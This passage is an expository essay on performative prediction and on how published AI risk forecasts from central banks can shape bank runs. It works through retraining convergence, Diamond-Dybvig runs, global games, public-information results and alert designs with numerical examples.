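Retraining works well in the coin example. If the forecaster begins with θ = 0.2, which ignores the forecast's own effect, the next three settings are 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable setting of 0.25.

For more general models, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The first limits how sensitive the world is to the model. They measure the difference between two distributions by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if this difference is never more than ε times the difference between the two models' settings. The second condition is that the error measure is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, by at least some amount γ, so that the best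 setting is clearly defined. The third is that the error measure is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the settings or the data.

Retraining then converges if ε is less than γ / β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ / γ. If εβ / γ is 0.5, ten rounds would shrink the distance about a thousandfold. The theorem also requires every round to use the full distribution of outcomes, not just a sample.

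If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For the supervisors who step in at 20%, a model trained on quiet years forecasts 5%, the supervisors do nothing, and the failure rate rises to 30%. The retrained model then forecasts 30%, the supervisors step in, and the rate drops back to 5%. The model alternates between the two forecasts for as long as the supervisors keep their rule. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

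They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low and the error measure is well behaved, so a central bank whose forecasts have little effect could retrain as usual without losing much accuracy. A bank whose forecasts have large effects has much less assurance of this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that stable and optimal models can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, and that retraining is then provably the wrong way to look for the lowest error.

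Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. In the original theorem, the public can react to a model's internal settings, which hardly anyone outside the institution would know. In a version by Mofakhami and colleagues that the survey describes, people react only to the model's outputs, and the convexity condition becomes much easier for neural networks to meet. Li and Wai dropped the convexity condition, but could show only that training reaches a point where small adjustments bring little further improvement. When several institutions' models affect the same population, retraining can still converge, but Piliouras and Yu found that it can also become chaotic. That may matter if a central bank, a supervisor and an international body all publish forecasts about the same lenders.

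### Calibrated forecasts are always attainable and sometimes useless

Most of these results still hold only if people respond smoothly. Perdomo's 2025 paper on calibration removes that condition by letting the forecaster randomise. In the 20% threshold example, the central bank could publish 19.99% for a random 60% of similar lenders and 20% for the rest. The failure rate would be 30% in the first group and 5% in the second, so the overall rate would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Anyone who treated 19.99% and 20% as the same forecast would find it perfectly calibrated.

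Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn forecasts of this kind, however abruptly people respond. An algorithm chooses each forecast in light of its past errors, so that errors in one direction offset errors in the other. The final forecaster picks at random from the rules the algorithm used. Its forecasts can match outcomes within many groups of cases as well as overall, a property called multicalibration. Perdomo shows that they are also performatively stable, at least for events that either happen or don't.

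Well-calibrated forecasts can still be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 50% and a slightly higher figure is almost perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can do in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

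If the event is a bank failure, the difference between those last two forecasts is the only thing that matters, but neither calibration nor squared error measures it. Perdomo notes that a forecaster could use an error measure that rewards particular outcomes, such as fewer failures. The published figure would then be partly a policy tool, and readers who knew this would have reason to discount it.

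Another survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), describes two opposing views of this problem. One is that a forecast's influence can be valuable, and the other is that forecasters should model people's reactions and adjust for them. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility, while trying to cancel a forecast's influence can mean giving up its benefits. This dilemma is acute for official warnings, because there is little reason to publish one that changes nothing.

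### How well the theory fits crises

Bank failures are rare, and retraining needs many cases. Suppose there are many lenders like the earlier one with nervous depositors. If the central bank starts by publishing 5% and retrains once a year, it will take nine years to get within a tenth of a point of the correct 12.5%, even if its staff can measure the true failure rate exactly each year. In practice, they can only estimate it. By the usual formula for independent cases, they would need to follow about 1,800 lenders for a year to estimate a 5% failure rate to within one point with 95% confidence. Failures tend to cluster, so they would actually need more.

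In Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retraining on samples, the required number of cases grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case. With ten measurements, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the required number of cases by roughly a thousand. Real models may need far fewer cases than this, but the BIS's neural network has 125 input series, and financial crises number in the dozens at most.

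Kehrenberg and colleagues think that repeated retraining is practical only when data are easy to obtain, which usually means simulated. They know of no solution when the data must come from the real world and people adapt slowly. A central bank could simulate its depositors only if it already knew how they respond, but it was hoping retraining would make that knowledge unnecessary. The experimental evidence has the same weakness. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but wrote the applicants' reactions into the simulation themselves. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how people reacted to each.

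The central bank could try to estimate the response function from its own past warnings. But if a single model always gives the same kind of lender the same figure, the staff cannot learn from the records how lenders would have responded to a different figure. To find out, they would have to publish different figures for similar lenders, which is reasonable for film recommendations but very hard to justify for banks.

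Abrupt reactions are a separate problem. In the S-shaped example, the actual risk rises by 2.2 points for every point added to the published figure between 20% and 50%, so repeated correction moves away from the fixed point at 30%. Repeated correction converges easily when the response is weak. If the nervous depositors' response were 0.05 + 0.05p, the fixed point would be 5.3%, and the central bank could publish its original 5% and ignore the warning's effect on depositors. The guarantees therefore weaken as warnings affect people more, and are weakest for warnings that might start a run.

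The basic theory also leaves out memory, assuming that the same model produces the same reaction whenever the central bank uses it. Brown and colleagues, whose work the 2026 survey describes, allow the current state of the world to depend on its previous state as well as on the model. Retraining still converges if the combined dependence is weak enough. This result covers people who adjust gradually to a model, such as borrowers who need a few years to change their finances. It may not cover depositors who change their minds about whether to trust the central bank.

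Such changes of mind could move the correct figure considerably. After several false alarms, the nervous depositors might react half as strongly, and the fixed point would drop from 12.5% to about 7.1%. If the central bank kept publishing 12.5%, it would keep overstating the risk and lose more of their trust. If a lender collapsed soon after a warning, depositors at the surviving lenders might react more strongly, making the actual risk 0.05 + 0.8p. Publishing 12.5% would then produce an actual risk of 15%, and the fixed point would be 25%. The central bank would need years of retraining to find the new figure, and the next failure or false alarm could move it again.

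## How a public warning can start a bank run

The formula for the lender with nervous depositors rests on an unexplained assumption that a higher published risk would lead depositors to withdraw more money. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed why sensible people might do this even when a bank's loans are good. Most later theories of runs build on its model.

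### A sound bank that cannot pay everyone at once

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each deposited 1. It keeps 20 in cash and has lent out the other 80. Each unit of loans will return 1.3 at maturity, but a buyer would pay only 0.7 for it today. Depositors can take out 1 now or wait for the loans to mature and receive 1.05. If they all wait, the bank will have 20 + 80 × 1.3 = 124 and will owe 105. In the terms of Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, the bank is solvent but illiquid, because its assets are worth more than its debts but it cannot turn them into cash quickly without a large loss.

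The bank pays the first 20 withdrawals from its cash. For each one after that, it has to sell about 1.43 of loans, which gives up 1.86 of future income to avoid a future payment of 1.05. After n withdrawals, where n is between 20 and 76, the depositors who wait can share

1.3 × [80 − (n − 20) / 0.7]

and the bank owes them 1.05 × (100 − n). The two amounts are equal when n is about 44.8, so the bank can pay them in full after 44 withdrawals but not after 45.

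| Early withdrawals | Loans sold | Left for those who wait | Each of them receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 104.0 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 14.3 | 85.4 | 1.05 |
| 45 | 35.7 | 57.6 | 1.047 |
| 48 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 57.1 | 29.7 | 0.74 |
| 76 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortfall at 45 withdrawals is tiny, and waiting still pays slightly more than withdrawing until the count reaches 48. A depositor who expects 30 withdrawals should wait. A depositor who expects everyone to withdraw should join them, because the bank can pay only 76 people and those who wait will get nothing. If all depositors share either expectation, it comes true. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by acting differently on their own.

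Waiting earns a depositor an extra 0.05 if the others stay calm, but gives up a 76% chance of getting 1 back if they all run. If the depositor thinks that either everyone else will run or nobody will, withdrawing pays more on average when the chance of a run is above 0.05 / 0.81, or about 6%. A warning can therefore start a run by convincing each depositor that there is a one-in-sixteen chance of the others panicking, even if it doesn't convince them that the bank will probably fail.

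The bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model can call in its loans early and get back what it lent, but it promises more than that to people who withdraw early. This lets savers share the risk of needing their money sooner than expected. In the numerical version in Diamond (2007), *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, someone who invests alone gets 1 by cashing in early or 2 by waiting, while the bank pays 1.28 early or 1.813 later. Cautious savers prefer the bank's terms. But the bank cannot pay 1.28 to each of 100 depositors from assets worth 100, and a depositor who expects more than about 56% of them to withdraw early should withdraw too. The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 for early withdrawals, but then savers would do no better than by investing alone.

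Almost anything that all depositors notice can set off a run. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, sunspots and "a negative government forecast". Diamond adds that nearly all depositors must see the trigger and believe that the others have seen it. A newspaper story could be enough even if many readers know it is false, since they may expect others to act on it. An official warning on the evening news would meet Diamond's condition very well.

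A bank can also prevent a run by limiting withdrawals. If the bank in the example announced in advance that it would stop paying after 44 withdrawals, everyone who waited would receive 1.05 no matter how frightened the others were, so only people who needed cash urgently would have a reason to withdraw. But a bank rarely knows how many people will need cash urgently, and if there were 50, the limit would leave six of them without money. Deposit insurance avoids this problem, and in the simplest version of the model it costs the government nothing, because the promise to pay is enough to stop the run.

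### How private doubts leave only one outcome

The 1983 model shows that a run can happen, but not how likely it is or how much a warning would change the odds. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, resolved a similar problem for currency markets. When speculators all know exactly how well a government can defend its exchange rate, there may be one equilibrium in which they all attack and another in which nobody does. Only one equilibrium remains if each speculator instead observes the government's position with a small individual error.

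Economists call this kind of model a global game, which is a coordination game where each player has a slightly different private signal about the true state. A depositor with a terrible signal about a bank will withdraw whatever the others do. A depositor with a slightly better signal knows that many others have probably seen terrible ones, so she expects them to withdraw and does the same. The depositor with the next better signal then has the same reason to withdraw. Similar reasoning runs down from depositors whose signals are so good that they would stay whatever the others did. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and depositors withdraw if their signals are worse than it and stay if they are better. This holds however small the errors in the signals are.

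*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) uses a simple regime change game to study citizens deciding whether to rise up against a government. Without the propaganda and committed rebels that the paper adds, the same algebra works for depositors deciding whether to withdraw. Withdrawing costs c and pays 1 if the bank fails. The bank fails if the share of depositors who withdraw is at least its strength, θ. A bank with a strength of 0.6 survives unless at least 60% of depositors withdraw. A bank with a strength below 0 fails even if nobody withdraws, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everyone does.

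Suppose people attack when their signal is below x*, and the institution falls when its strength is below θ*. Two conditions determine these cutoffs:

- A person whose signal is exactly x* is undecided, so that person must put the chance of a fall at c.
- At strength θ*, the share of people attacking must be exactly θ*.

If errors follow a bell curve, the chance in the first condition is Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) and the share in the second is Φ(√β(x* − θ*)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β is the precision of the private signals (one divided by the variance of their errors). The two quantities add up to 1. Since the chance equals c, the share attacking is 1 − c, and the institution falls if its strength is below 1 − c.

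Which institutions fail depends heavily on the cost of attacking, but not on the precision of the private signals. At a cost of 0.5, people bring down institutions with a strength below 0.5. If withdrawing is so easy that the cost is only 0.1, they bring down every institution with a strength below 0.9, including a bank that could survive the loss of 80% of its deposits.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied this method to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. The mathematics is harder there because more withdrawals don't always strengthen the reason to withdraw. Once a bank is out of money, each extra person in the queue makes a newcomer less likely to be paid. Goldstein and Pauzner still found a single outcome for each state of the economy, so they could calculate the probability of a panic and relate it to the terms of the deposits.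 *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* builds on their model, but its signals are about how much the bank's loans would bring in if it had to call them in early. A warning about falling loan prices could then start a run even if nobody doubted that the borrowers would eventually repay.

*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), gives a shortcut for finding the outcome when private errors are very small. The undecided depositor acts as if every share of the others withdrawing, from none to all, were equally likely. At the example bank, withdrawing would then return 0.97 on average and waiting only 0.68, so the shortcut predicts a run even though the bank's loans are healthy. This is too pessimistic for most real banks, because many depositors are insured or inattentive. It may be more accurate for a bank that relies on large, watchful, uninsured depositors.

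### Why a public warning outweighs its information

Now suppose that the central bank publishes its own estimate of the institution's strength, y, with precision α. Solving the same two conditions with this extra information gives:

α(θ* − y) = √β · Φ⁻¹(θ*) + √(α + β) · Φ⁻¹(c)

Suppose withdrawing costs 0.5, the typical error in a depositor's private estimate of the institution's strength is 0.1, and the typical error in the central bank's is 0.25. If the central bank publishes an estimate of 0.5, the institution fails if its strength is below 0.5, just as it would with no public estimate. If the central bank publishes 0.4, the institution fails if its strength is below 0.66. An institution with a true strength of 0.6 would therefore survive the first announcement but not the second, even though the second is off by only 0.2, which is smaller than the central bank's typical error.

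The published figure adds little information, because it is less accurate than what each depositor already knows. If depositors cared only about the institution's strength, the lower figure would raise the private signal at which they withdraw by 0.016. In the model, that threshold rises by 0.205, about 13 times as much. The rest of the increase comes from depositors' guesses about what the others will do, since each knows that everyone else has read the same 0.4. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the two increases the publicity multiplier.

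If the central bank had instead sent each depositor a separate estimate with an independent error, the threshold would have stayed at 0.5. Some depositors would have received alarming figures, but they would have had no reason to think that the others had too.

Morris and Shin therefore think markets can be acting rationally when they seem to overreact to a central bank that has only stated the obvious. Their survey also describes an indirect test by Michael Chwe, who studied advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. He found that the advertisers who pay its unusually high price per viewer tend to sell things people want more when others have them too, such as Macintosh computers, rather than batteries. Chwe had to judge which products belonged in that group, and buying a computer is very different from joining a bank run, but the result fits the theory.

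### How a precise warning can bring back two outcomes

The left side of the equation above is a straight line with slope α, and the right side is a curve whose slope is never less than √(2πβ). They are therefore certain to cross only once if

α ≤ √(2πβ)

If the public estimate is more precise than this, some published figures allow more than one outcome. Depositors can then predict each other's beliefs so well that the chain of private doubts no longer determines whether they withdraw.

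The public estimate can reach this limit even when it is less accurate than what depositors know privately. If the typical private error is 0.1, two outcomes become possible once the typical public error falls below about 0.2. If the private error is 0.01, the limit is about 0.06. The exact limit depends on the model. In a game where the benefit of staying rises gradually with the institution's strength, the limit under Morris and Shin's condition is about 0.17 for a private error of 0.1.

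Suppose the central bank improves its model until its typical error is 0.1, the same as each depositor's, and publishes a strength of 0.5. The threshold can now be almost 0 or almost 1. An institution with a true strength of 0.6 survives in the first case and fails in the second, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. With these errors, any published figure between about 0.21 and 0.79 allows both outcomes. A higher figure allows only the calm outcome, and a lower one allows only the run. More precise forecasts are therefore most dangerous for middling institutions, whose survival is in doubt. Testing the accuracy of AI risk models would miss this drawback of improving them.

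*Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication* (Galvão and Shalders, 2019) examines how much a central bank should reveal when its disclosures can cause a crisis by coordinating people's actions. In the model, the bank does best by sending one of two messages, a policy that leaves only one possible outcome. A published percentage would give the public far more detail than either message.

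### Morris and Shin's case against public information, and Svensson's reply

Public information can also do harm when there is only one possible outcome. In *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), people want their actions to be close to both the truth and what everyone else does, with a weight of 1 − r on the truth and r on matching others. One person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when people's actions are close to the truth.

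Each person sees a public signal y with precision α and a private signal x with precision β. The best action is:

[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

If the two signals are equally precise, someone who cared only about the truth would weight each at 50%. With r at 0.75, people weight the public signal at 80%. Private errors tend to cancel out across a population, but an error in the public signal moves everyone in the same direction.

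Suppose r is 0.75 and the loss, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, is 1 when there is no public signal. A public signal one-eighth as precise as the private one raises the loss to 1.33. At half the private precision the loss is back to 1, and at equal precision it is 0.68. In general, a more precise public signal increases the loss when α / β, the ratio of public to private precision, is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). If people have no private information, more precise public information always reduces the loss.

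Svensson (2006), in a comment on the paper, argued that it favors transparency, although many readers had taken it as an argument for central banks to say less. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one-eighth, at r = 0.75, and is negative when r is below one-half. More precision can therefore do harm only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely, since central banks spend far more on economic analysis than any individual does, and earlier research had found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones.

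Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply and called the remaining question empirical. They pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be fairly precise to be better than none. The ratio of public to private precision must exceed 2r − 1, which is 0.9 when r is 0.95.

They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In their example, everyone's private opinions share a mistake, and the central bank can use two sources, one of which also contains that mistake. Including that source makes the bank's estimate more accurate but raises the average loss from 0.35 to 0.39. Svensson answered that a central bank that simply averaged private opinions would pick up only half as much of the shared mistake as the example assumes. Using both sources would then reduce the loss to 0.20.

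This part of the dispute matters for AI warnings because models like the BIS's neural network take their inputs from market prices. If traders share a mistake, the model will probably repeat it, and the central bank will then publish it with official authority. Morris and colleagues worried that if a central bank shapes market beliefs too effectively, it will "see merely its own reflection" when it looks to the market for guidance.

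Svensson makes the stronger argument about the original model, at least for subjects like inflation, where a central bank probably knows more than any one trader. But James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly.

Svensson's reply is also less reassuring about warnings that name a bank. In the 2002 model, losses grow smoothly as people move away from the truth, without any collapse. In a run, a small change in beliefs can force the example bank to sell loans for 56 when they would have returned 104. Svensson's defense also relies on the central bank's information being precise, but in the global game that precision can make a run possible at a bank that would otherwise have survived.

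### Why insolvency and fear look the same from outside

A warning can reveal that a bank is insolvent, or it can frighten depositors away from a bank that would have paid them all. Suppose a second bank looks just like the first, but its loans will return only 0.9 at maturity. If everyone waits, it will have 20 + 80 × 0.9 = 92, or 0.92 for each depositor. A depositor at the second bank should therefore withdraw even if all the others stay, while withdrawing from the first bank makes sense only if enough others do.

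Diamond and Dybvig contrast their theory with one that Irving Fisher set out in 1911, in which depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover its debts. A warning about such a bank would be true and could stop new savers from putting money in. But if the bank's assets still covered its debts, a warning would cause the loss it predicted by starting a run.

An outside observer would see the same events at both banks. The central bank issues a warning, depositors queue, the bank sells its loans for 0.7 each, and it closes after paying 76 people. The loans at one bank would have returned 1.3 and those at the other 0.9, but neither bank still holds them at maturity. An investigator could follow the loans to their new owners and see whether the borrowers repaid. Even this might mislead, because a run can force a bank to call in loans, which interrupts the projects they were funding and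 could turn good loans bad. Diamond and Dybvig consider this interruption the main damage that runs do.

Panic can cause bank failures even when every bank that fails is weaker than every bank that survives. In the simple global game with a cost of 0.5, institutions with a strength below 0 fall whatever people do, those between 0 and 0.5 fall only because people expect them to, and those above 0.5 survive. A researcher who compared balance sheets would find a strong link between weakness and failure, and might wrongly conclude that panic had played no part.

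A warning can also be a mix of the two kinds. When the central bank published 0.4 for an institution with a strength of 0.6, it gave depositors a little information about the institution and a much stronger reason to worry that others would withdraw. After the failure, officials could attribute it to the institution's real weaknesses, while critics could attribute it to the run.

A supervisor who can read the loan files is in the best position to judge whether the bank could pay its depositors if they all waited, but must do so before the warning goes out. Once a run has forced the bank to sell its loans, the supervisor's earlier estimate may be the best evidence of whether the bank could have paid.

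## Announcements designed to prevent panic

Depositors run on a sound bank because each fears that the others will leave first. An authority could prevent such a run if its announcements gave all depositors a reason to stay. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) describes a policy that does this in theory. The authority promises to issue an alert at a set time in the very near future if the bank is certain to fail by then. If no alert comes, all the depositors stay.

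### Two depositors and an alert

Basak and Zhou begin with two depositors and a bank that may be doomed, middling or strong. Whatever the depositors do, a doomed bank fails and a strong one survives. A middling bank fails if either depositor withdraws. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of being doomed, a 90% chance of being middling and a 5% chance of being strong.

In this example, each of two depositors can withdraw at once, or wait briefly and then decide. Withdrawing at once pays 1. Staying to the end pays 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. Waiting and then withdrawing pays 1, or 0.97 if the bank would have failed anyway. With no announcement, staying pays 1.9 on average if the other depositor stays and 0.1 if the other withdraws. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both stay and one where both withdraw, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

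Now the authority promises to issue an alert just before the second decision if the bank is certain to fail even without further withdrawals. This is the case if the bank is doomed, or if it is middling and one depositor has already left.

A depositor who plans to withdraw whether or not the alert comes should do so at once, because waiting can only cost money. A depositor who waits and sees the alert should withdraw, since 0.97 is better than nothing. The two sensible plans are therefore to withdraw at once or to wait and withdraw only if the alert comes. If no alert comes, everyone who has waited will stay, so the bank will survive.

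It remains to show that waiting is better than withdrawing at once. The worst case for someone who waits is that the other depositor has already gone. The bank then survives only if it is strong, and waiting pays

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02

This is slightly more than the 1 a depositor gets by withdrawing at once. If the other depositor also waits, the average rises to about 1.95. Waiting is better in both cases, so both depositors wait, and the bank fails only if it would have failed anyway. The argument works if the cost of waiting is less than the chance that the bank is strong divided by the chance that it isn't, a ratio of about 0.053 here.

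### Why silence reassures

The authority could instead announce at the outset that the bank is not doomed. Depositors would learn the same thing from the authority's silence once they had all waited. But the announcement doesn't rule out a run, because depositors can hear it without waiting and still panic.

Waiting for the alert is different because it has a cost. Suppose both depositors planned to withdraw even if no alert came. They would do better to withdraw immediately, but then a middling bank would be certain to fail by the time of the announcement, and the authority would have to issue the alert. So if no alert came, the bank must be strong and withdrawing would be a mistake, which means the depositors cannot consistently plan to withdraw without an alert.

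The alert must take account of withdrawals that have already happened. If it depended only on the quality of the bank's loans, early withdrawals could cause a middling bank to fail without any alert being issued, so depositors would have less reason to wait. Basak and Zhou's 2022 draft of *Panics and Early Warnings* notes that many real warning systems may not take withdrawals into account. The AI models described earlier would not do so either, because market prices and newspaper articles would not show that depositors had withdrawn a tenth of a bank's deposits that morning.

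### How soon the alert has to come

The full model has many depositors, who can withdraw at any time and may have different private information. It needs two main assumptions. The first is that depositors lose little by waiting briefly. The second, which Basak and Zhou call doubt, is that every depositor thinks the bank might be doomed but also sees at least some minimum chance that it would survive even if everyone withdrew.

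In the version about bank runs, the bank is safe until a shock arrives, such as a wave of loan defaults. Depositors will wait if the chance of the shock arriving before the alert is less than

[ε / (1 − ε)] × (gain from staying / loss from leaving too late)

where ε is the minimum chance that the bank could survive anything. At the example bank from the discussion of runs, staying earned an extra 0.05. If leaving too late loses the whole deposit and ε is 5%, the limit is about 0.26%. If the shock is equally likely at any moment in the next 90 days, the alert has to come within about six hours. If depositors who leave too late still recover 90% of their money, the authority has more than two days.

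Basak and Zhou compare their alert to bank stress tests and cite several studies that found the American test of 2009 effective. Supervisors announced its procedures on 10 February and published the results on 7 May. A wait of almost three months is hard to reconcile with the figures above. Depositors would have needed much more confidence in the banks, or much better protection against loss, for this mechanism to explain the test's success.

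Some depositors may be so pessimistic that they leave immediately. Basak and Zhou also solve a global game in which this happens, where the errors in depositors' private information follow a bell curve. The table applies their formula to the same bank, assuming that depositors who leave too late lose everything.

| Time until the alert | Chance the shock comes first | Withdrawals a bank must be able to withstand to survive |
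|---|---|---|
| No alert | – | 95% |
| 4.5 days | 5% | 50% |
| 22 hours | 1% | 17% |
| 2 hours | 0.1% | 2% |

A slow alert can still save many banks, although some panic remains possible. But an alert may be useless if the shock has already hit, because the bank can then fail at any moment and depositors who wait even a minute may lose their place in the queue.

### Planning for the worst response

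The authority may have to make a single announcement, with no time for anyone to wait. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies this case. The authority in the paper assumes that if depositors could reasonably respond in more than one way, they will choose the most harmful response.

Suppose there are 100 banks, with strengths spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5. As before, banks below 0 always fail and banks above 1 always survive. Depositors have no private information and stay with a bank if it has at least a 50% chance of surviving.

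| Announcement | Banks that survive the worst response |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Exact strength of each bank | 25 |
| Pass for banks above 0.5, fail for the rest | 50 |
| Basak and Zhou's alert, if it comes in time | 75 |

If the authority publishes exact strengths, depositors can run on every bank below 1, the strength needed to survive any run. If it publishes only whether each bank passes a mark of 0.5, this protects the banks between 0.5 and 1, because depositors can't distinguish them from an equal number of banks that could survive any run. A depositor at a bank that passes sees a 50% chance that it will survive even if everyone else leaves, so staying is reasonable whatever the others do. However, the 25 banks between 0 and 0.5 collapse, although they could have survived if their depositors had stayed.

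Inostroza and Pavan prove that the best announcement always leads everyone to take the same action, even when people have different private information. This is because a regulator can add to any announcement a list of the banks that would survive the worst response to that original announcement. Depositors at those banks can then rule out exactly the cases in which staying would have been a mistake, so they all become more willing to stay.

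But the authority must not let depositors agree on how strong the bank is. Some depositors stay because their private information suggests the bank could survive anything. Others are less confident, and stay because they expect the first group to stay. If everyone learned that the bank's strength was 0.6, nobody could count on the first group to stay, and a run would again be possible.

A simple pass or fail is the best announcement if a depositor who starts out more optimistic than another stays more optimistic whatever the authority announces. This condition holds when the errors in depositors' private information follow a bell curve. Inostroza and Pavan give an example where it does not hold. Investors will put money into a bank only if they think its chance of survival is at least, say, 52%, and a pass alone leaves their estimate at 50%. If the authority also says whether the bank's condition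 is middling or extreme, the investors who are more pessimistic about extreme banks are more optimistic about middling ones. In each case the more optimistic investors invest, the rest follow them, and every bank that could survive does.

The best test passes every bank above some mark and fails every bank below it if the authority cares enough about saving the stronger banks in particular. If the authority only wants to minimize the chance of bank failure, it may do better to pass some weak banks and fail some stronger ones, because this makes it harder for depositors to work out a bank's true strength. A supervisor would have trouble defending such a test to the owners of a stronger bank that failed it.

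An imperfect AI model can undo the benefit of mixing stronger and weaker banks. Suppose the model passes the right 50 banks and also five that should have failed. Only 25 of the 55, or 45%, could survive a run of any size, so depositors who know the error rate may run on all 55. To make a pass credible again, the authority would have to raise the pass mark to about 0.6 and give up five banks it could otherwise have saved.

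Inostroza and Pavan's *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design* (2023), a supplement to the main paper, extends the result about common action to an authority with imperfect information. The authority must still be able to predict whether a bank would survive the worst response to its announcement. The backtests of the BIS models did not measure this ability, which differs from forecasting failures in past data.

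### Promising to speak if confidence slips

An authority can also stay silent and promise to release information only if depositors start to lose confidence. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) names this policy after the "Fed put", investors' belief that the US Federal Reserve will step in when markets fall. A put option protects its owner against a fall in price.

The authority sets a target for how many depositors stay. If the number falls too far short, it releases evidence that will probably raise confidence a little but has a small chance of lowering it a lot. Suppose depositors put the chance that a bank is strong at 60%, and would leave whatever the others did if that estimate fell below 40%. The evidence might raise their estimate to 61% with a probability of 10/11, and lower it to 50% with a probability of 1/11. The weighted average is still 60%, as it must be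 if depositors interpret the evidence correctly.

If 61% is not enough to stop the withdrawals, the authority releases more evidence of the same kind until staying is the best choice whatever others do. Depositors who foresee this expect the others to stay, so they have no reason to leave. In the main version of the model, the authority has to release evidence only if depositors are too pessimistic at the start. Its promise to release more is credible because even the bad result leaves confidence at 50%, where the authority can use the same method again.

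An informational put is meant to keep depositors from withdrawing while the bank can still survive. Basak and Zhou's alert comes when nothing can save the bank, and all remaining depositors then withdraw at once. They accept that their policy is a poor choice for an authority that wants to delay a failure or limit withdrawals. Depositors who receive no alert learn that the bank isn't doomed, whereas they learn nothing new about the bank from silence under an informational put.

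Koh and colleagues assume that depositors get chances to switch between staying and leaving at random times, not all at once, which gives the authority time to correct a small loss of confidence before it grows. The policy also fails if depositors are so pessimistic that they would leave even if everyone else stayed. In that case, the authority should release precise information immediately, because waiting makes confidence harder to restore.

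An AI model could support this policy only under unusual conditions. The authority would need to know the odds of good and bad results before releasing the results. If bad results came one time in four instead of one in eleven, the promise would reassure far fewer people. The authority would also need evidence in reserve. A central bank that published its model's latest estimates every morning would have little left to release when withdrawals began.

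### What errors and leaks do to silence

Missed failures are the errors that most weaken silence as reassurance. In the example of the two depositors, an AI model might sometimes fail to issue the alert when the bank is certain to fail. A depositor who trusted the silence would then get nothing instead of 0.97. Waiting is still sure to be better than withdrawing at once only if the model misses fewer than 2.3% of such cases. The invented crisis model described earlier missed 20%, which would be good enough if depositors saw a 20% chance that the bank was strong, because the limit would then be about 23%. Silence is therefore least reliable as reassurance about banks that people already distrust. Basak and Zhou prove that their general result also holds if missed failures are rare enough.

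A false alarm does little to change what depositors can infer when there is no alert, but it can destroy a bank. Suppose the model detects every doomed bank but also issues an alert for 10% of the others, and both depositors follow it. The failure rate rises from 5% to 14% because the withdrawals bring down middling banks that would have survived. Yet 97% of the banks that received alerts would fail, so the model would appear very accurate.

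If the authority has promised an announcement at noon and nothing has appeared by five past, depositors cannot tell whether the bank is safe or the model is still running, and they may withdraw their money before they find out. The authority could avoid this by publishing a statement at noon in either case.

If a leaked draft shows that an alert is coming, the people who see it withdraw first, and those who waited as agreed are last in the queue. Even if the draft is wrong, the early withdrawals can make the bank's failure certain and the final alert correct.

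A reassuring leak can also make panic possible again, even if the news is true. Basak and Zhou point out that if depositors learn early that the bank is not doomed, this removes one of the doubts on which the policy depends. Depositors might now lose nothing by waiting and then withdrawing anyway, so the authority can no longer assume that those who waited intend to stay.

If new information leaks after the announcement, depositors may act on it. Basak and Zhou show that the authority can handle this by scheduling another alert soon after each piece of information arrives, provided the pieces arrive far enough apart. A model that updates its estimates every few minutes could make this impossible if those estimates regularly leaked.

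### How one alarm affects the next

In Basak and Zhou's model, the authority has no reason to lie, because it issues the alert only when failure is already certain. An authority that expects to issue more warnings must also consider whether people will believe them. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency, such as the World Health Organization, that privately receives early information about a series of threats. The agency's reputation is the audience's belief about how accurate that information is.

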